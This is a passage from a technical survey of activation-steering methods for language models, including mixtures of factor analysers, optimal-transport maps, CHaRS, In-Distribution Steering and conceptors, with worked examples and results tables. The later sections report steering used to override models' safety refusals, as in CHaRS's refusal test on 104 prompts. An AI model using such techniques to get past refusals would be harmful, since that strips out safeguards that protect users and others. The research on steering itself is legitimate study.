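They suggest using the measure to compare steering vectors too, but a high similarity would be misleading there. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) give nearly the same scores, but adding their weights to an activation moves it in nearly opposite directions. In the earlier paper's experiments, steering with a direction that detected truth in every domain slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with directions specific to one domain increased it.

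### Dividing activation space into regions

Both uses of the covariance require labelled examples of a concept that the researcher chose in advance. The mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which Shafran and colleagues fitted to activations from general text, needs no labels. It treats each activation as the result of a random process. The process first picks a region k, with a probability πₖ that is higher for more common regions. It then draws ten numbers, z, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the activation is

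h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centroid and Wₖ is a matrix with ten columns, each a direction in which activations in this region vary together. The noise ε has a separate variance for each coordinate, and all regions share these variances.

Each region is therefore a Gaussian with a low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance, Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. With 32,000 regions in Llama-3.1-8B, the centroids and directions take up about 1.4 billion numbers, compared with about 270 billion for full covariances. Rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged, so the individual columns have no fixed meaning and only the ten-dimensional space they span is well defined.

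To find out which region an activation belongs to, Shafran and colleagues use Bayes' rule. The probability of region k is

πₖ N(h; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(h; μⱼ, Cⱼ),

where N(h; μ, C) is the density at h of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C. The nearest centroid doesn't always win. Suppose that region A has its centroid at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and that an equally common region B has its centroid at (5, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. The point (3, 0) is closer to B's centroid, but it belongs to A with a probability of 60%, because A is long in that direction.

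Training starts by running K-means, which groups nearby points, on a sample of 4 million activations. Gradient descent then adjusts the centroids, directions, noise variances and region probabilities together to make the training data as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B.

### What the regions contain

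A trained mixture describes an activation with two vectors, the centroid of its region and an offset within the region. In one region of Llama-3.1-8B that covers films and fiction, moving an activation towards the centroid makes genre words such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely. One of the region's own directions promotes words about fantasy and adventure, another promotes words about television series, and a third promotes words about spies and detectives.

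Regions in Gemma-2-2B tend to be narrow, often covering a single word, and become narrower as their number grows. In Llama-3.1-8B, most remain broad even with 32,000 regions. So the number of regions a concept occupies depends on the model and the researcher's settings as well as the concept.

Themes can spread over neighbouring regions, as emotions do. To find out how often this happens, Shafran and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether each of 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the theme in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. Asking the same question about three randomly chosen regions instead would show how readily GPT-5-mini finds a common theme.

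Shafran and colleagues also compared MFA with SAEs. They decomposed 50 activations with each method and judged which parts a person could make sense of in context. On average, these parts made up 96% of the total length of all parts for MFA and 29% for SAEs.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. MFA has only two parts to judge, and a long centroid can raise the score by itself. If the centroid had length 9 and the offset length 3, understanding the centroid alone would give 0.75. The researchers also judged SAE and MFA parts differently. For an SAE direction, a language model decided whether an existing description fitted the context. For an MFA offset, students checked whether the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours in the region but not with the most distant points.

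A useful description must be accurate as well as easy to understand, so it also matters how closely each method reproduces the original activation. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs have the lower error in all settings, but in their own results, MFA with 32,000 regions has the lower error in two of the four layers. In layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, its error is 0.004, compared with 0.023 for the SAE.

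The same figures show that the covariances reduce error. K-means with the same number of regions replaces each activation with its nearest centroid and has 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of MFA. Activations unlike those from the training text remain a problem, because MFA has to assign them to some region even if none fits.

### Finding where a model stores a fact

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether MFA can find the part of an activation that controls a specific answer. In the RAVEL tasks, they replaced part of one activation with the corresponding part of another and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly, for example about a city's continent. In MCQA, a multiple-choice task, they checked whether the swap changed which option the model picked.

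The table gives the accuracy of MFA and four other methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) and SAEs find directions without labels. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses labelled examples to learn which coordinates to swap, and distributed alignment search (DAS) uses them to learn the directions themselves.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
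| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

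MFA beats SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five, but it beats DAS only on continents. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training data instead of using the large mixtures trained on general text. They then used labelled examples to choose which centroids and directions to swap. The SAEs were not trained on the benchmark's texts. The table therefore doesn't show that a mixture trained on general text would find these facts as well.

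Two further tests separate the contributions of the centroids and the covariances. In the first, Shafran and colleagues swapped only the MFA centroids in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy hardly changed on the RAVEL tasks (86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country), but it fell from 80 to 39 on the multiple-choice task. So the option the model picks depends on where an activation lies within its region, which the centroids alone don't capture.

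The second test replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser, which has one set of directions for the whole space. It matched MFA on RAVEL but reached only about 35 on the multiple-choice task in both models. For the RAVEL facts, either centroids or one global set of directions is enough. The multiple-choice task seems to need both, at least in this family of methods. But PCA, which also has a single global set of directions, scored 77.9 in Gemma-2-2B and 74.3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat MFA. So a method can do fairly well on this task without dividing the space into regions.

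### Steering towards a centroid

For steering, Shafran and colleagues move the last token's activation part of the way to a centroid:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ.

This is the blend that Zhao and colleagues used, but with μₖ, a location in the cloud of activations, in place of a probe's weights. We can also write it as h′ = h + α(μₖ − h), so the direction of the push depends on where the activation starts, whereas a concept vector pushes every activation in the same direction.

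Adding multiples of the centroid instead worked much worse, scoring 0.124 on average in a test on 100 regions of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.24 for the blend. One likely reason is that a centroid also contains whatever all activations have in common, so adding it counts that part twice. Subtracting the average of all activations from the centroid first would avoid this and produce a mean-difference vector with general text as the negative examples.

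In the main test, each model continued the words "I think that" under fifteen steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they matched the concept and how fluent they were, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. MFA scored higher than SAEs and mean-difference vectors in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score in Gemma-2-2B and raised it by about a third in Llama-3.1-8B, except at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores.

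Prompting the model to discuss the concept and ReFT-r1, a method that learns a steering direction from labelled examples, both worked better than MFA. MFA did better than SAEs because the text it produced expressed the concept more strongly, though the text was less fluent. In Gemma-2-2B, average fluency was 0.84 to 0.90 for MFA and 0.97 to 1.00 for SAEs.

Shafran and colleagues also steered towards different concepts with different methods. They scored MFA on descriptions of its own regions, but scored SAEs and mean differences on descriptions of SAE directions. MFA had the easier task if its regions typically cover broad topics, such as films, and SAE directions typically cover something more specific. A fair comparison would test every method on the same concepts.

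The benchmark used only the centroids, so the covariances could affect the scores only by influencing where training placed the centroids and which texts belonged to each region. Shafran and colleagues also steered along the directions in Wₖ, but only to produce examples. In a region about superheroes, one direction favours words connected with Superman and another favours words about film studios. Running the benchmark with K-means centroids would show whether fitting covariances helps when steering with centroids. Other methods compute a steering map from a Gaussian mixture and use the covariances directly.

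## How can a model be steered by mapping one distribution onto another?

If we have one Gaussian for angry reviews and another for joyful ones, we can look for a map that turns the first distribution into the second. Many maps do this, so we need a rule for choosing one. In optimal transport, we choose the map that minimizes the average squared distance the activations move.

### The shortest way from one Gaussian to another

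As before, μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the angry activations, and μ₁ and Σ₁ are those of the joyful ones. If the covariances are equal, the optimal map is

h′ = h + (μ₁ − μ₀),

which is ordinary steering with the mean-difference vector at strength 1.

For any map, the average squared movement equals the squared length of the average movement plus the variance of the movements. Every map that turns the angry distribution into the joyful one has the same average movement, μ₁ − μ₀, so the best map is the one whose movements vary least. A constant shift moves every point by the same amount, so its variance is zero. It also leaves the covariance unchanged, so when the two distributions have equal covariances, it produces exactly the joyful distribution.

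When the covariances differ, a constant shift puts the cloud in the right place but with the wrong shape. The optimal map is then

h′ = μ₁ + A(h − μ₀), with A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

The map takes the activation's deviation from the angry mean, multiplies it by A, and adds the result to the joyful mean. The half powers are matrix square roots. Along each axis of the angry cloud, Σ₀ gives the variance, Σ₀^(1/2) gives the standard deviation, and Σ₀^(−1/2) gives one divided by the standard deviation.

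The factors of A apply from right to left. The rightmost factor makes the angry cloud round, with variance 1 in every direction. The middle factor stretches the round cloud until its covariance is Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2), a distorted form of the joyful covariance. The leftmost factor undoes the distortion, leaving Σ₁. If the two covariances are equal, the factors cancel and A is the identity matrix.

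A simpler matrix, Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2), also gives the right covariance, but it generally rotates the cloud as well. The rotation doesn't change the final distribution, only which activation goes where. For example, if both clouds are round and equally wide, we could turn the angry cloud by 180 degrees before shifting it and still get the joyful distribution, but an activation two units to the left of the angry mean would end up two units to the right of the joyful mean. The longer formula only stretches and squeezes along perpendicular axes, which minimizes the average squared distance that activations move.

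In one dimension, the map is

h′ = μ₁ + (σ₁/σ₀)(h − μ₀),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations. Suppose the angry activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the joyful ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The mean shift takes the point 2 to 5, which is four joyful standard deviations from the joyful mean. Optimal transport takes it to 4, two standard deviations out, just as far out as it was in the angry cloud.

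After the mean shift, 32% of the shifted activations lie more than two joyful standard deviations from the joyful mean, compared with 5% of joyful activations. The discrepancy is much larger when an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates that all behave this way. A typical shifted activation then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 128 from the joyful mean, while nearly all joyful activations have distances between 62 and 66.

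### Matching the covariance as well as the mean

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, seem to have been the first to derive both maps for steering language models. They looked for the affine map (one that multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector) that changes the activations of one concept least. If the steered mean must equal the target mean, this map just adds the mean-difference vector. If the covariances must match too, it is the optimal transport map for Gaussians. The derivation doesn't assume that activations are Gaussian, but if they aren't, only the mean and covariance are sure to match.

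Once the means match, no linear classifier can distinguish the steered activations from the target ones better than chance, but the steered activations may still form their own cluster. Singh and colleagues proved that also matching the covariances removes this clustering on average, meaning that a steered activation is as far from other steered activations as from target ones.

They tested this on short biographies from the web. They steered the vectors of men's biographies towards women's, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession from a list of 28. The bias score measures how much the classifier's success rate differs between men and women in the same profession.

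| Model | Bias, no steering | Bias, mean only | Bias, mean and covariance | Accuracy, no steering | Accuracy, mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6% | 78.3% |

Matching the covariance made a large difference for BERT and Llama-2, where the mean shift had almost no effect. In a similar test on tweets, which used dialect instead of gender and sentiment instead of profession, the two maps reduced bias about equally.

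In a third test, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. The toxicity of the most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the mean shift and to 0.29 with the full map. Both maps also made the text less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text lower probability. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the mean shift and to 30.7 with the full map. The main results include only one strength for each map, so a stronger mean shift might have reduced toxicity as much as the full map at the same perplexity.

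### One coordinate at a time

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) treats each coordinate separately, because a full covariance matrix is hard to estimate and store. Optimal transport in one dimension preserves order, so the smallest source value goes to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. The paper's method, Linear-AcT, sorts both lists of values, pairs them up, and fits a straight line through the pairs. If the source values are −1, 0 and 1 and the target values are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, the line maps a source value h to 3 + 0.5h. Another version, Mean-AcT, only shifts the mean.

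The steering strength λ blends the original activation with the transported one:

h′ = (1 − λ)h + λT(h),

where T is the fitted map. Full transport is λ = 1. In the example with means 0 and 3, λ = 0.5 produces a distribution halfway between the two, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.75.

An affine map can move points in the wrong direction when they are far from the data it was fitted to. The map in that example moves the point 20 left to 13, although the joyful mean lies to the right of the angry one. When removing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore leave a coordinate unchanged if its value is outside the range observed in the source texts. They also fit the maps one layer at a time, with the maps for earlier layers already applied, because steering one layer changes the input to the next.

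Their tests on toxicity and truthfulness let us see what the correction for spread adds to the mean shift:

| Test | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic continuations, Llama-3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Llama-3-8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

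It adds very little. Only the difference in truthfulness for Gemma-2-2B is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

The correction did matter for choosing the strength. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards seven concepts, using 700 sentences with each concept and 700 without. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, and a language model detected the concept in 87% of the generated sentences. Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5, and a vector made from a probe's weights at about 5. Users of Linear-AcT can therefore start at a strength of 1 instead of searching for a good value, as the other methods require.

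The same method works on image generators. In SDXL, full transport raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to about 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

Linear-AcT treats coordinates separately, so it ignores correlations, as the diagonal covariance in GCS does. If both coordinates have variance 1 in both groups, but their correlation is 0.8 among angry reviews and −0.8 among joyful ones, Linear-AcT changes only the means. The full map would also shrink the cloud to a third of its width along (1, 1) and stretch it to three times its width along (1, −1).

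Other researchers have since used the same idea. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes steering as moving one distribution of activations onto another at minimal transport cost, and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) presents another transport-based method.

### A separate shift for each cluster

A single Gaussian describes a concept poorly if the concept's activations form several clusters. Rodríguez and colleagues found that individual coordinates mostly have a single peak, but this doesn't rule out clusters. Two clusters separated along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates can overlap almost completely in each coordinate.

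*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, ICML 2026) models the source and target distributions as mixtures of Gaussians. Its method, CHaRS, matches source clusters to target clusters, then moves each activation according to the clusters near it.

Suppose activations are single numbers, with two equally common source clusters at 0 and 10 and two equally common target clusters at 2 and 7. The source mean is 5 and the target mean is 4.5, so the mean-difference vector is −0.5. Adding it moves the first cluster from 0 to −0.5, away from both targets, and the second from 10 to 9.5, still 2.5 above the nearest target. Pairing 0 with 2 and 10 with 7 gives an average squared distance of (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, while the opposite pairing gives (49 + 64)/2 = 56.5. Optimal transport uses the pairing with the smaller average, so it shifts the first cluster by +2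 and the second by −3.

In the general method, each pair of source and target clusters has its own affine map. The method moves an activation by a weighted average of these maps, with weights that depend on the probability that the activation belongs to each source cluster, computed with Bayes' rule as in MFA. In practice, Abdullaev and colleagues simplify this by finding the clusters with K-means and assuming equal covariances within each pair, so every affine map becomes a shift from one centroid to another. They then compute a table P whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the share of all activations that should go from source cluster i to target cluster j. Each row must add up to the size of its source cluster, and each column to the size of its target cluster. Among such tables, they choose one that keeps the total transport cost low, with an added term that spreads each cluster over several targets and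 makes the computation fast and stable.

For a new activation h, the shift is

v(h) = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ)(bⱼ − aᵢ) / Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ), with k(h, aᵢ) = exp(−|h − aᵢ|² / 2s²),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the source and target centroids. The function k is close to 1 near a centroid and falls towards 0 further away, and s sets how quickly it falls. The steered activation is h + αv(h). With one cluster on each side, this is the mean-difference method.

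The width s determines how much the clusters matter. The table gives the shift in the example for a narrow and a wide setting:

| Width s | Shift at 0 | Shift at 3 | Shift at 5 | Shift at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.98 | +1.51 | −0.50 | −2.98 |
| 20 | −0.34 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.66 |

With the narrow setting, each cluster gets almost exactly its own shift, and the shift changes smoothly between clusters. With the wide setting, every activation gets roughly the global shift of −0.5, so the first cluster again moves the wrong way.

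Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They measured toxicity with a trained classifier and a language model as judge. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and method | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0 |
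| Gemma-2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, unsteered | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4 |

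CHaRS leaves less toxicity in all three models, though the classifier's figures for Gemma differ by only one or two texts in a thousand. Abdullaev and colleagues write that CHaRS does not degrade general ability relative to Linear-AcT or the unsteered model. Their figures don't quite support this, since perplexity is higher and MMLU lower with CHaRS in every model.

They also steered FLUX.1, an image generator, towards a cyberpunk style and a sketch style. They showed 44 people pairs of images, one from each method, and asked which image matched the style better and which matched the caption better. The participants chose CHaRS for matching the style in 54% of the cyberpunk pairs and 79% of the sketch pairs, and for matching the caption in 60% and 63%, respectively.

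### Do the clusters make the difference?

The toxicity table has no row for the mean-difference vector, so we can't tell from the results whether CHaRS does better because of its clusters. Makarov (2026) made the missing comparison in *One Vector or Many?* on Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B.

Makarov starts from the fact that averaging the shifts of the source clusters, weighted by cluster size, always gives the mean-difference vector. In the example, +2 and −3 average to −0.5, and so do the bad pairing's shifts of +7 and −8. This holds because every valid table P moves all of each source cluster and fills each target cluster exactly, so the average starting point is the source mean and the average destination is the target mean. CHaRS can therefore differ from the mean-difference method only if the clusters near an activation get much more weight than their sizes alone would give them.

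In thousands of dimensions, the nearest cluster may not get much more weight than the others. CHaRS sets the width of k according to the median squared distance from the activation to the centroids. Suppose k is exp(−d²/m), where d is the distance to a centroid and m is this median. If m is 100 and the nearest centroid has a squared distance of 90, the nearest cluster gets only about 11% more weight than a cluster at the median. The distances to near and far centroids can easily be this similar, because activations scatter widely around their own centroid when there are so many dimensions.

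Makarov compared the released CHaRS code with adding the mean difference at every layer, measuring toxicity and perplexity in both models at two strengths. In all eight cases, the two methods were equivalent within the margins Makarov had set beforehand, 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

Makarov then built a version that could differ from the mean-difference method. It used 32 clusters fitted to individual tokens instead of averages over texts, a table P that sent each cluster to only a few targets, and a narrow k. At strength 3, it left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean-difference vector in Gemma and 51–61% less in Granite. The gain also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers in Granite, but with only one of them in Gemma.

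However, another map from the same clusters, which gives nearly every token the same shift, also left 14–30% less toxicity than the mean difference. This map ignores cluster sizes, so small clusters count as much as large ones and the result is a different global vector. If 90% of the activations in the example went from 0 to 2 and 10% from 10 to 7, the mean difference would be +1.5, but the unweighted average shift would still be −0.5. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better single direction, and it is still unknown how much comes from treating tokens differently.

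Abdullaev and colleagues' test of the number of clusters doesn't settle the question either. They ran it on only one task, which measures how often steering overrides a model's refusals on 104 test prompts. They tried up to 15 clusters and found no clear trend, although several settings did better than a single cluster. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering succeeded on 99 prompts with five clusters and on 95 with one. They appear to have chosen the best number of clusters using the same prompts, which would favour CHaRS even if the number of clusters had no effect.

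### Setting the strength from the target distribution

A researcher can also keep the mean-difference vector and use the target distribution only to decide how far to push activations along it. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) sets the strength separately for every token and layer, pushing each activation as far as possible without leaving the region where activations with the target behaviour normally lie.

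To define this region, they collect last-token activations from prompts where the model shows the behaviour and prompts where it doesn't. They use principal component analysis to keep only the directions that account for 40% of the variance, and compute the mean and covariance of the target activations in this smaller space. The region contains every point whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is below a threshold ε, chosen so that 95% of the target activations fall inside.

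The strength is the largest α for which

d(h + αv)² ≤ ε²,

where v is the mean-difference vector and d is the Mahalanobis distance in the smaller space. The left side is a quadratic function of α, so the solution is the larger root of a quadratic equation. If the line through h in the direction of v misses the region altogether, there is no root, and the method uses the α that brings the activation closest to the target mean.

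In the one-dimensional example with means 0 and 3, v is 3 and the region runs from 2.02 to 3.98. An activation at 0 gets a strength of 1.33 and one at 2 gets 0.66. An activation at 5 gets −0.34, so the method pulls it back. All three end up at 3.98, the far edge of the region. The method prevents activations from going too far, but it doesn't reproduce the target distribution. In more dimensions, activations keep their differences in directions other than v, but those that can reach the region still end up on its boundary.

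Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three behaviours: hallucination, a preference for immediate rewards, and refusal. They compared their method with steering at a fixed strength of 1 or 1.5 and with MERA, which pushes an activation until its dot product with the steering vector reaches a set threshold. A positive success score is the share of responses lacking the target behaviour that steering corrected, and a negative one is the share of good responses that it spoiled. The table shows their results, averaged over the six models.

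| Method | Hallucination | Immediate reward | Refusal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 7.7 |

MERA also adapts its strength and does about as well on the first two behaviours. On refusal, it often steers so strongly that the text breaks into fragments. Its perplexity there reaches 27.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. The limit on distance seems to prevent this breakdown, though the text is still slightly less fluent than with a fixed strength of 1.

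The comparison with a fixed strength is less clear. In Gemma-2-2B, the average strength over all layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33 for In-Distribution Steering and 0.08 for the fixed strength of 1. So some of In-Distribution Steering's advantage may come from steering more strongly, rather than from steering each token by the right amount.

The limit also applies only to the directions the method keeps. The other directions hold 60% of the variance, and the steering vector can push an activation far out along them without changing the measured distance. Keeping more directions did not help. Steering in Gemma-2-2B worked best when the kept directions held 30–42% of the variance, which Vogels and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of judging distances in many dimensions.

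### Too few examples for the covariances

None of these methods uses the full covariance matrices of a large model's activations. Singh and colleagues compressed Llama-2's vectors from 4,096 to 768 dimensions before fitting their maps, Rodríguez and colleagues ignored correlations between dimensions, and Abdullaev and colleagues assumed that the two distributions have equal covariances. A few hundred examples are too few to estimate the full matrix, as with the covariance of probes in GCS.

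Even estimating a separate variance for each coordinate can make the map less accurate. Suppose the source and target have the same variances, so that a constant shift is the right map, and a researcher estimates the variances from 100 examples of each. The estimated ratio σ₁/σ₀ is then typically wrong by about 10% in each coordinate. Multiplying by these ratios displaces an activation by about a tenth of its distance from the mean, in a random direction. Rescaling is worthwhile only if the true standard deviations differ by more than their estimates would by chance.

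Abdullaev and colleagues tried giving each cluster its own diagonal covariance on the refusal task. Success fell from 99 of the 104 prompts to 90 with five clusters, and from 95 to 89 with one. They suggest there was too little data to estimate the variances, but with one cluster, each variance was estimated from more than 400 examples.

A different explanation is that they fitted the map to last tokens but applied it to every token. Unlike a constant shift, which moves all activations equally, an affine map moves activations more the further they are from the source mean, as with the point that went from 20 to 13. Activations at other positions in a text may be very far from the mean of the last tokens. Singh and colleagues suspected that the same mismatch was why their maps reduced toxicity less than the best existing methods.

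### Matching distributions without matching meaning

A map can reproduce the target distribution perfectly and still change what a text is about. Suppose half the angry reviews are of comedies and half are of dramas, but 90% of the joyful reviews are of comedies. Any map that turns the angry distribution into the joyful one has to turn most angry drama reviews into joyful comedy reviews, because only 10% of joyful reviews are of dramas. With one cluster for each genre, CHaRS would send 80% of the drama cluster to comedy. The mean-difference vector contains the same bias but spreads it over all reviews.

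The clusters may not correspond to kinds of meaning either. Abdullaev and colleagues list examples from ten clusters of instructions and label each cluster by its subject. But the instructions in a cluster often begin with the same verb, such as "Outline" or "Develop", so K-means may have grouped them partly by wording.

Optimal transport pairs activations by distance, assuming that the nearest target preserves the rest of the content, but it doesn't always. When Abdullaev and colleagues steered the caption "A man standing in front of a few horses on the street" towards cyberpunk, the horses became cars. They count this as preserving the meaning because both are means of transport, but a user who asked for horses might see it as a change in content.

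Pairs of examples that differ only in the concept would provide the missing information about which activation in one set corresponds to which in the other. The image-style experiments had such pairs, because each caption appeared both with and without the style words, but neither Linear-AcT nor CHaRS uses them. Linear-AcT sorts the values of each coordinate separately, and CHaRS clusters the two sets independently, so both lose the pairing between images from the same caption.

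## How can a covariance define the subspace to steer in?

Transport maps use the covariance to set how far each activation should move. A covariance can also determine which directions to steer in. This assumes that if a concept's activations vary mainly along a few directions, those directions hold most of what the model represents about the concept.

### From a cloud to a subspace

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix point along the axes of the cloud, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. In the earlier example with covariance [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], 90% of the variance lies along (1, 1). If we keep that axis and drop the other, we get a line through the origin, which is a true linear subspace. To project an activation onto it, we multiply by

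P = UₖUₖᵀ,

where the columns of Uₖ are the k eigenvectors we keep, each scaled to length 1. Here P takes the point (3, 1) to (2, 2).

It is often unclear how many axes to keep. In *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, Jaeger (2014) used a sine wave to drive a network of 100 neurons that feeds its own state back in at every step. The variances along the axes fell off roughly exponentially and never reached zero. Keeping every axis with some variance would therefore have changed nothing, and he considered any smaller number essentially arbitrary. He instead gave each axis a weight between 0 and 1.

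### The conceptor

The matrix that does this is the conceptor. It is the matrix C that minimises

E|x − Cx|² + α⁻²|C|²,

where x is an activation, E is the average over the concept's examples, and |C|² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term is smallest when C leaves every activation unchanged, and the second when C is zero. The number α, called the aperture, sets the balance between them. (In this section, α is always the aperture, and β is the steering strength.)

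Let R = E[xxᵀ] be the average outer product of the activations, a table of the average products of every pair of coordinates. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to C is zero, which gives

(I − C)R = α⁻²C.

Moving the terms with C to one side gives R = C(R + α⁻²I), so

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

C has the same eigenvectors as R, and an eigenvalue σ of R becomes the weight σ/(σ + α⁻²):

| Eigenvalue of R | Weight, α = 0.1 | Weight, α = 1 | Weight, α = 10 |
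|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With an aperture of α = 1, the conceptor mostly keeps the first axis, halves the second and nearly removes the third. A large aperture keeps almost everything. The right aperture depends on the size of the activations, because doubling every activation has the same effect on the weights as doubling α.

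The steered activation is h′ = βCh. This rule multiplies the activation, whereas a concept vector adds to it.

### What centring changes

R measures spread around the origin, while the covariance Σ measures spread around the mean μ. Since R = Σ + μμᵀ, the eigenvector of R with the largest eigenvalue points roughly towards the mean if the mean is far from the origin.

Suppose the average joyful activation is (5, 1) and the average angry one is (5, −1), with little variation around either. The first coordinate represents something all texts share. A conceptor built from the joyful activations keeps mainly the axis through (5, 1). Projecting the angry average onto that axis gives about (4.6, 0.9), which is on the joyful side because the projection turns part of the shared component into joy.

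If we build the conceptor from both groups together, the mean is (5, 0), and the shared component and the emotion lie on separate axes. The conceptor then multiplies the angry activation's −1 by a positive weight, so it stays negative. It can strengthen or weaken the emotion relative to everything else, but it can't turn anger into joy.

With centring, we subtract a mean m first and add it back afterwards:

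h′ = βC(h − m) + m.

R includes the concept's displacement from general text if m is the mean of general text. Using the mean of the concept's own examples instead makes R their ordinary covariance, which contains no information about how they differ from other text.

### AND, OR and NOT

Jaeger also defined logical operations on conceptors. A OR B is the conceptor we get by adding the two R matrices, which amounts to merging the examples. NOT A is I − A, so it keeps what A removes. A AND B is

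(A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹,

which keeps only directions that both conceptors keep. When A and B have the same axes, we can calculate the result for each axis separately:

| Weights in A and B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 and 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The first row differs from ordinary logic, where A AND A equals A. Jaeger proved that many of the usual laws still hold, including double negation and De Morgan's rules, but that the distributive and absorption laws do not.

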